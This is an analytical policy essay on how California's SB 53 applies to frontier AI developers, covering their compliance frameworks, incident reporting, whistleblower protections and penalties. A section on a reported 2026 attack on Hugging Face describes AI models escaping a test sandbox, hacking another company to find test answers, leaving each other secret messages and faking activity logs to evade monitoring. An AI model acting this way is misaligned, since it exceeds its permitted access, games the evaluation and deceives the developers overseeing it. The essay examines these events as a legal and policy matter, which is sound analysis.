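When SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, most of the leading developers already had a voluntary framework. They could revise it to meet the law, or keep it and write a second document for regulators. Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on December 19, 2025. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Eleven days later, xAI (2025) revised its existing policy, renamed it the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and added a statement that it complies with SB 53. OpenAI published a separate legal document on May 28, 2026, almost five months after the law took effect.

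In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks, along with related documents such as Anthropic's compliance framework. All the related documents came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the other companies seem to rely on a single framework.

| Company | Latest framework relevant to SB 53 | Published | Separate from the voluntary policy? | Thresholds |
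|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 19, 2025; version 2 on July 24, 2026 | Yes | Tiers for four kinds of risk; those for manipulation are at an early stage |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | Yes | Three tiers, described in words, for three kinds of risk; none for manipulation |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 30, 2025; revised June 30, 2026 | No | Two numerical limits in December; a general criterion replaced one of them in June |
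| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | No | Thresholds in five areas, up from three |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 7, 2026 | No | Levels of risk, described in words |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | No | Critical capability levels, described in words |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | No | Has thresholds; no version since the law passed |
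| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | No | No capability thresholds |

Amazon's and NVIDIA's documents are older than the law, but that does not show either company is breaking it. California keeps no register of covered developers, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether SB 53 applies to either company. If it does, the company has to update its framework only "as appropriate".

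### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's compliance document is 20 pages long and has seven parts: an introduction, risk assessment and mitigation, security, reports on models, outside experts, responsibility within the company, and changes to the framework. The part on risk assessment and mitigation takes up more than half of the document.

OpenAI wrote the document to serve as its frontier AI framework in California and as the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework in the European Union. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must keep such a framework and send every update to the EU's AI Office, so European officials can see a fuller account of OpenAI's methods than the document OpenAI must follow in California.

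Much of the vocabulary in OpenAI's document is European. OpenAI uses "systemic risk", the EU's term, for both the systemic risks in European law and the catastrophic risks in SB 53. It calls its report on a new model a "Safety and Security Model Report" and explains that this is California's transparency report. It also decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is "acceptable", allowing for "safety margins". SB 53 does not require developers to state how much risk they accept, but the European code calls for "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). OpenAI discusses how much risk is acceptable but gives no figure.

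OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released and, "in some cases", to internal use that creates risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase from the last item in California's SB 53.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks. For cyberattacks, they are roughly as follows:

- **Tier 1:** the model helps no more than public resources do, or gives technical help with known methods of attack.
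- **Tier 2:** the model removes bottlenecks that keep small organisations from attacking on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets.
- **Tier 3:** without human intervention, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

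The upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, including the comparison with tools from 2021. The tiers for loss of control are newer and harder to apply. A Tier 2 model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI separates alternatives with "or" in some other tiers but not in this one, so a model that did expert-level work without showing that it could evade monitoring might stay in Tier 1.

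OpenAI places a model in a tier by first running tests that stand in for the real danger, with threshold scores set in advance. Low scores can help rule out a higher tier, but the tests alone do not prove that a model has reached one. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and makes a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

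The legal document is much less specific about safeguards. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it does not link them to each tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The document omits the requirement that a Tier 3 weapons model have safeguards while OpenAI is still building it.

OpenAI is also cautious about involving outsiders, writing only that it "may solicit and obtain" advice from external experts, including independent testers. The Preparedness Framework promised outside tests, but with heavy qualifications.

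In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies "relevant parts" of that framework to particular legal duties. The Preparedness Framework can also cover models too small to count as frontier models, because it does not depend on a legal compute threshold.

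### What changed in the single documents

xAI changed very little to comply. Zhu compared its August 2025 policy with the December version and found nine material changes, meaning changes to what the company had committed itself to do. Five were new commitments, three were stronger versions of old ones and one was weaker. xAI copied the statutory definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. It also named outside standards that it consults, including the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, which is the subject of SB 53's first item.

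Besides its limit on answering restricted questions, the December version kept a rule that a model could be released only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The standard was weak, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, but outsiders could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced the MASK limit with a general promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security. These are European terms, and they gave outsiders less to check.

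Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its change log that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The yearly minimum in SB 53 and the European code seems to have led Microsoft to relax its own schedule. But Microsoft also broadened the framework, adding loss of control and harmful manipulation to the 2025 version's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy.

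Meta changed its measure for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", according to its change log. This is a smaller retreat than it appears, because under the old policy staff also had to reduce the risk to a moderate level. Under the new one, Meta can release such a model only with strong additional evidence that its safeguards will withstand attack. Meta also added 57 commitments in the same revision, far more than any other company in Zhu's comparison. In April 2026, Google strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven.

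Zhu traced twelve revisions from 2023 to 2026 and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including new commitments among the changes lowers the share to just under half.

Zhu mainly wanted to know whether companies tell readers what they have changed. A change counted as "silent" if a person reading only the company's explanation of the revision would not learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. By this strict standard, 64% of the changes were silent, compared with 30% by a looser standard that accepted a vague mention of the kind of commitment involved. Changes that weakened a commitment were silent more often than changes that strengthened one by the strict standard (70% against 52%), but the difference was small by the looser one (about 33% against 30%). Companies seem to mention the promises they weaken,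 but vaguely. Zhu was the only human coder and used language models to check the results.

SB 53 has not visibly reduced the share of changes that companies make silently. By the strict count, 60% of changes were silent in revisions finished before the law took effect and 67% in those finished afterwards. Two of the five later revisions are poor evidence about the law, since one is from the Korean company Naver and the other concerns Anthropic's voluntary policy. In the remaining three, from Google, Meta and Microsoft, the share was almost the same, at 66% (85 of 129 changes).

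SB 53 requires a developer to publish its reasons for a material change to its framework, but not a list of what changed. Zhu proposes requiring the list too. In their legal documents, Anthropic and OpenAI promise a changelog as well as reasons. Zhu found no explanation for xAI's June revision, which contained 44 changes that Zhu classed as material. Whether SB 53 required xAI to explain the revision depends on what "material" means, which the law does not define. Zhu applied the word to individual commitments, whereas the law applies it to the framework as a whole.

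### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

Anthropic said in December 2025 that it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. A reasonable argument for keeping a separate policy is that a company can set ambitious goals in it without risking a penalty for missing them.

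Anthropic's voluntary policy still shapes its legal compliance framework. The company published version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on July 8, 2026, and sixteen days later revised a threshold for automated AI research in the compliance framework to match. Readers cannot check the framework's earlier revisions because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the website that hosted them and left only a changelog.

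The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, objects to the arrangement. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. On this view, Anthropic left its detailed promises out of the compliance framework, so the law can enforce only the vague ones. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's tiers.

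One of Anthropic's security commitments gained legal force but lost most of its detail. In version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company planned independent checks of its threat models, audits of a sample of its security controls, and tests by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped this passage in February 2026. The closest counterpart is now in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

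Gallagher also points out that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development in version 3.0, two months after separating the documents. When it introduced the compliance framework, Anthropic had written that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is accurate, but making the old policy legally binding would probably not have prevented this, because SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, and Anthropic explained the change at length.

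### Whether a voluntary policy is also binding

SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its contents, not its title, and gives developers no procedure for designating one document as the binding one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the kind of protocols the definition describes, as did the version of Anthropic's policy in force when legislators wrote the bill. A policy that omits one of the ten required matters, such as incident response, could still be a framework, though an incomplete one, because the law lists those matters under the developer's duty rather than in the definition.

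The wording of the duty gives the companies a good answer. As Morrison Foerster (2025) summarises it, a large developer must comply with "a frontier AI framework". Anthropic does this if it follows its compliance framework, and the wording doesn't clearly require it to comply with a second one.

California's Attorney General could reply that this defeats the purpose of the law. Legislators wanted to make the practice set out in the voluntary policies mandatory, and a company that writes a less detailed document for the state leaves much of that practice voluntary. But legislators also removed the requirement for specific detail from the bill, so they accepted that some frameworks would contain little detail. Penalising a company for breaking a promise the law never required would also encourage it to withdraw the promise.

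Anthropic therefore probably has a better argument than OpenAI, since it stated before the law took effect which document was which. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and its legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. Internal governance is one of SB 53's ten matters, so the Attorney General could argue that the appendix is part of the legal framework. The Preparedness Framework is also the only OpenAI framework in Zhu's collection from January 1 to May 28, 2026, so if OpenAI was complying with the law then, it was presumably through that document.

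A voluntary policy can still have legal consequences, because SB 53 separately bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy could face a penalty for the claim, even if breaking the policy carried none.

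## Release reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection

A framework describes what a developer plans to do. SB 53 also requires developers to report on what happens afterwards, and it protects some of the employees who might reveal that a report is wrong or missing. Of these provisions, only the requirement to report when releasing a model clearly comes from company practice.

| Duty in SB 53 | Developers | Recipient | Relation to company practice |
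|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must include more | The public | Copied from the system card |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | New |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | New |
| Anonymous reporting channel for staff | Large | The company's officers and directors | Similar to Anthropic's channel, with fixed deadlines added |
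| Ban on retaliation against whistleblowers | All | Attorney General, federal authorities, some people inside the company | New |

### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, or at the same time. The California Legislature requires every frontier developer to include seven things:

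- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A large frontier developer must also summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework
- the results of those assessments
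- how far outside evaluators took part
- anything else it did to meet the framework's requirements for that model

A start-up could fit the first list on one page. The second list is roughly what a system card already covered, and legislators acknowledged this in the text, which lets a developer comply by publishing the information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". Trade associations had asked for almost exactly this, and a company that already published thorough cards had little to change.

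The law improves on the voluntary system card in two ways. A company could previously publish its card weeks after releasing the model, as CDT complained that Google had done, but it must now publish the report no later than the model. The report must also cover the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for, so readers can compare the report with the framework.

But legislators required only summaries. A developer could probably comply by writing that experts had tested the model for biological risk and found it below the relevant threshold, without describing the tests or giving a score. Outsiders would then have almost nothing to check. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, so most of the detail in today's better system cards is still voluntary.

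Developers can also redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that a developer only uses internally or shares mainly for outside testing, because it does not count either as deployment. A developer could use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing anything about it.

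### Summaries of risk from internal use

Legislators partly filled this gap by separately requiring large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about.

This goes beyond company practice. Some companies discussed internal use in their frameworks and system cards, but they chose what to disclose and when. The state now has a right to regular information about models the public may not know exist.

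Legislators made the assessments confidential when they rewrote the bill in September. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

Confidentiality has a good justification here, since an assessment might describe weaknesses in a developer's monitoring that an attacker, or conceivably a model, could exploit. The reason for telling legislators so little is less clear. SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. The yearly report that Cal OES must write does not have to cover them either.

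The summaries are also infrequent. If a developer finishes an assessment the day after sending one, the state may not hear about it for three months. Anything urgent therefore has to reach the state as an incident report.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them without authorization or exfiltrates (steals) them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
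2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

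The second kind requires a disaster large enough to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. For the first and third, one injured person is enough. Only the fourth can apply when nobody has been harmed.

In September 2025, legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed among the concessions to opponents. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would therefore not have to tell California unless someone was hurt. This is a strange result for a law about catastrophic risk, because the theft itself creates the danger and the state would want to know before any injury occurred.

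A frontier developer of any size must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Besides the basic facts, the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES is only required to review those from developers.

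New York's 72-hour reporting period can start sooner than California's 15-day period. Suppose a developer's security team finds alarming evidence on a Monday, and its lawyers conclude two weeks later that the event was a critical safety incident. In California, the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the lawyers reached that conclusion. In New York, the period could start that Monday, because a reasonable belief that an incident occurred is enough to start it. A developer that warns the police within 24 hours must still report to the new state office, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

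The idea of incident reports came from SB 1047 and Bommasani and colleagues, not from the companies. Company frameworks contained plans for responding to incidents internally, but those plans did not oblige anyone to tell the state.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The definition faced its first serious test within seven months of taking effect. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them.

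The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Two models took part, one of them unreleased. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

No death or injury is known, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident. OpenAI had plainly lost control of the models in the ordinary sense, but the third kind also requires a death or injury. The second kind doesn't fit either, because no published account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the clause on deceptive techniques could apply.

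Deception is the easiest part to establish. The news site Mission Local reports that METR, which investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Faking the logs is a clear example of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, because developers use activity logs to see what a model has done. The messages alone might show only that the agents had found a convenient way to cooperate.

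The exclusion for evaluations is more contentious. The statute excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceptive techniques against the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, writing that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. However, KQED's own summary of the attack supports the narrower reading, because it says the models "were told to hack" but not to leave the isolated environment or break into another company.

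OpenAI wanted the models to stay contained during its test. It could reply that hacking consists largely of getting round controls, so a hacking test naturally elicits some of this behaviour. That argument would work better for a case from April, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system.

The hardest question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The clause does not require catastrophic harm, so the attack's limited damage does not rule this out. The models carried out an autonomous cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which are kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. It is reasonable to conclude that similar models could do far more damage to a hospital or a power company than these did to Hugging Face.

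OpenAI has a fair counterargument. At an August 10 hearing, its witness, John Lindsay, said that three unusual conditions had combined to allow the attack: improvised communication between test runs, a highly persistent internal model, and reduced safeguards. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Lindsay said these conditions did not represent normal deployment. On this view, the attack revealed a fault in one test environment, which OpenAI has since redesigned, and is weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. But SB 53 covers risks from developing a model as well as from deploying it, so the unusual conditions do not exempt the attack. Legislators also did not specify the baseline for an increase in risk or how large the increase must be.

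A court could therefore reasonably find that the fourth clause covers the attack, but OpenAI has a serious defence because the clause requires an increase in catastrophic risk. The legal research group LawAI concluded that it "seems far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory reporting under the California, New York and Illinois laws.

State officials sounded more certain. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the faked logs. In September, after the findings were public, Cal OES told Mission Local only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but the statement does not explain why this incident fell outside the fourth clause.

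Most public discussion left out that clause. The Assembly's background paper describes the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and KQED describes it similarly. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, understood loss of control to require 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But one injury would be enough under the third clause, and the fourth doesn't require any.

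If the attack did qualify, the due date for OpenAI's report is unclear. A 15-day deadline counted from July 21, when the company announced its role, would have fallen on August 5, but OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. METR and Redwood Research, which also took part in the investigation, studied only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

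Even on a generous reading, the definition does not cover Anthropic's incidents. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, said that the company and an outside evaluator had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet, although the model was told it had no access. The models did not break out of the test environment, and Guru's account contains no sign that they deceived Anthropic. Without injury or deception, the incidents fit none of the four kinds in the definition. One of the models was also not a frontier model, and the law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models.

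Senator Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. In July, he had told KQED that SB 53 was strong but that the work was not finished. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

### What the state has received and published

It is not publicly known whether any developer has filed a critical safety incident report. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow at the hearing whether the state had received any reports through its portal. Snow did not say, replying instead that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold. He had said earlier that the state learned of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents from voluntary public disclosures. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

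The portal is running. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page for the office's cybersecurity branch, links to it and says that developers and members of the public can use it in confidence. The page lists two kinds of submission: reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use assessments. It does not say how many of either Cal OES has received, and it gives no guidance on the wording that matters most in the Hugging Face case, such as what counts as a deceptive technique or an increase in catastrophic risk.

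After the summer's incidents, the cybersecurity branch briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53. Snow said the branch was also "establishing standard operating procedures" for reports about frontier AI. The law had been in force since January, so the state was apparently still working out how to handle a report seven months after developers could first have been required to file one.

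Outsiders cannot request the incident reports, because these are also exempt from the public records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The yearly report should show whether Cal OES reviewed any incidents, but readers may learn little about what happened in each one from combined figures.

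*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, states that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Several members of the original 2025 working group, including Singer and Cuéllar, helped write it. That group had advised the state to start with a narrow definition of reportable incidents so that reports would not overwhelm officials. After one summer of incidents at three companies, excessive reporting does not appear to be the immediate problem.

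### Employees who report dangers

If a developer wrongly decides that an incident is not reportable, the state may learn of it only from an employee. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says more broadly that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

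SB 53 bans frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Developers also can't use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, so an honest and reasonable mistake is protected.

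The working group had pointed out that a company might break its own safety policy without breaking the law. Large developers are now legally required to follow their frameworks, so the ban on retaliation for reporting violations covers employees who report a breach. It also covers those who report that a company failed to file a required incident report. An OpenAI security employee who had seen the faked logs and reasonably believed that the company had to report them could have gone to the Attorney General with this protection, even if a court later disagreed about the fourth clause.

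The protection for reporting a danger goes further. It applies even if the developer has broken no law, and it covers models too small to count as frontier models. Arnold and colleagues had asked for similar protection in 2025, but for public safety risks in general, not just catastrophic ones.

Few people qualify for these protections, however. The law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A biosecurity tester clearly qualifies, but a billing engineer who happens to see the test results does not. Legislators also removed contractors from coverage in September 2025, although companies often rely on outside specialists to test their models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

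California already had a general whistleblower law that protects employees who report violations, and SB 53 preserves it for people who are not covered employees, so "illusion" is too strong. The billing engineer could still report that the company had broken its framework, but would have much less protection when reporting a catastrophic danger that broke no law. This gap matters because the safety team may also have missed a danger that the framework failed to anticipate.

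The protected recipients are the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and other covered employees with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists and Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives incident reports. An employee who went to Cal OES would have to rely on the general law.

Covered employees who face retaliation have a strong position in court. They must show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

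Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Anthropic already had one, but SB 53 adds fixed deadlines. Developers must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report.

The RAISE Act has no equivalent of these rules, so it does not protect an employee who reveals that a developer has missed New York's 72-hour deadline.

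## The duty to follow one's own framework and the first accusations of breach

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework mainly risked bad publicity, unless someone could show that it had misled the public. SB 53 changes company practice most by making the breach itself unlawful, even if no law required what the company promised.

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and it made a similar accusation in September. In November, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but it listed older laws on the front page of its complaint.

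### What the state can penalise

A large developer must both "implement" and "comply with" its framework. The two duties overlap, but a company could meet one without the other. If it sets up a committee to review every release and then releases one model without that review, it has implemented its framework but has not complied with it.

The penalty section, which Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces, applies to a large developer that does any of the following:

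- fails to publish, or to send the state, a compliant document that the law requires
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law bans
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Legislators did not explain how to count violations. Suppose a company promises to run three tests before every release, then releases two models without running any of them. A court could count one violation per release, for a maximum penalty of $2 million, or one per skipped test, for a maximum of $6 million.

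These sums are small for the companies concerned. The framework duty applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

In the text that AGORA reproduces, the ban on false statements has two parts. A frontier developer of any size must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not make such a statement about whether it is implementing or complying with its framework.

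In September 2025 legislators added an exception for statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable under the circumstances. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exception among the concessions to opponents. A statement has to meet both conditions, so an honest but unchecked claim would probably not qualify.

The exception covers only statements. Suppose an engineer misreads a log, and the company announces that it ran every test it had promised when it had missed one. If the mistake was reasonable, the announcement is lawful, but missing the test is still a breach of the framework. Good faith is not a defence to that breach, though it could reduce the penalty, because the amount depends on severity.

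Companies can redact a framework for the same reasons they can redact a transparency report. They must comply with the whole framework, so a promise in a redacted passage presumably still binds them. Outsiders could not tell if a company broke such a promise, but the Attorney General could, at least in principle, because the company must keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Whether the duty rewards vague promises

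Critics argue that this design, though meant to make frameworks binding, encourages companies to promise as little as possible. A company writes its own promises and can face a penalty for breaking them. Exact promises are easier to break, and breaches of them are easier to prove, so a company that wants to avoid penalties will write vague ones.

The argument's first assumption, that companies are free to write what they like, is nearly true. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. But the state can penalise a company for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a general statement of good intentions would not meet the law's definition of a framework.

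It also assumes that vague promises are much harder to enforce. Two of Gallagher's cases partly support this. In August 2025, xAI published a 50% limit on the MASK dishonesty test. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. If this had happened after SB 53 took effect, the Attorney General could have built most of a case from the two published numbers.

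Google had made a looser promise, to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

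To prove a breach, the state would have to find out which model Google was running and which evaluations it had done. The vague wording would be a smaller obstacle, because a score that more than doubles is a material increase on any ordinary reading. Loose language therefore protects a company less than the critics suppose. xAI's answer shows that a company can dispute even an exact number by arguing about which models the number applies to.

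The argument about vagueness also assumes that an exact promise brings legal risk and no legal benefit. Under SB 53, a company indeed gets no credit for promising more, but the risk is small. The penalties are low, and a company can withdraw a promise by changing its framework and publishing its reasons. So it can make exact promises and drop them when they become inconvenient. This weakens the argument, but it also means that the duty to comply is weak.

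It is harder to tell whether companies have responded this way. Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal documents are less detailed than their voluntary policies, but Meta made many new commitments when it revised its framework in April 2026.

Companies also had strong reasons to loosen their promises before any law applied. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on why the company gave up its binding commitments in early 2026. Karnofsky said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors kept building. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. The policy was voluntary, so the pressure came from the market rather than the threat of a fine.

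The argument is therefore convincing about the new compliance documents, where lawyers had to decide how much of a detailed policy to carry over, but less so about company practice in general, because the detailed policies still exist.

Gallagher would stop companies from writing the standards they have to meet. She compares AI with accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the rules for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, by contrast, has said that SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing standards, because AI changes too quickly for officials to define the best ones. Gallagher partly agrees, in that she does not want officials to write the technical rules themselves.

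### Loosening a framework just before a release

SB 53 treats changing an inconvenient promise very differently from breaking it. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need permission and can rely on the change immediately.

Suppose a company's framework promises four weeks of outside testing before it releases any model in its highest risk tier. On March 1, the company's tests put a new model in that tier. On March 10 the company deletes the promise, and on March 12 it releases the model without outside testing. It has until April 9, four weeks after the release, to publish the new framework.

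The Attorney General could argue that the company broke the law on March 12. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with and publish "a frontier AI framework", which suggests that it must follow the version the public can read, so the old version would bind the company until it published the new one. The company would reply that the 30 days run from the modification, so the modification has to come before publication. The company's reading fits the statute's wording better, but no court has ruled on the point.

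The company would still have to be careful about what it said on March 12, because its transparency report must summarise the steps it took to meet its framework for that model. If it wrote that it had met every requirement, without mentioning that it had just deleted one, readers would naturally assume it meant the version of the framework on its website. That could be a misleading statement about compliance, and the company would struggle to show that it had acted in good faith.

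A company must also follow whatever its framework says about making changes. OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to present material updates to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so skipping the committee would be a breach even if the change was lawful. A company could bind itself more tightly by promising to publish every change before it takes effect, as Anthropic did in its voluntary policy in 2025.

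SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. The company could probably satisfy the requirement by writing that its rivals had released similar models without outside testing, and the main consequence would be embarrassment.

If the company had released the model on March 12 and changed the framework on March 14, it would have broken the law, because the promise would still have been in force at release. A company that forgets or misreads a promise can therefore face a penalty, while one that plans ahead can avoid it by changing its framework before release.

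OpenAI rewrote a safety policy at a similar moment in 2026. On August 18 Constantin reported that it was revising its Preparedness Framework as its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and on September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold. What is known about the safeguards suggests that OpenAI was not loosening its policy to suit the model, although the timing looks suspicious. OpenAI said that Astra needed stronger safeguards than earlier models, and Constantin reports that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. By then OpenAI also had a separate legal framework, so it could have argued that the 30-day rule did not apply to the Preparedness Framework.

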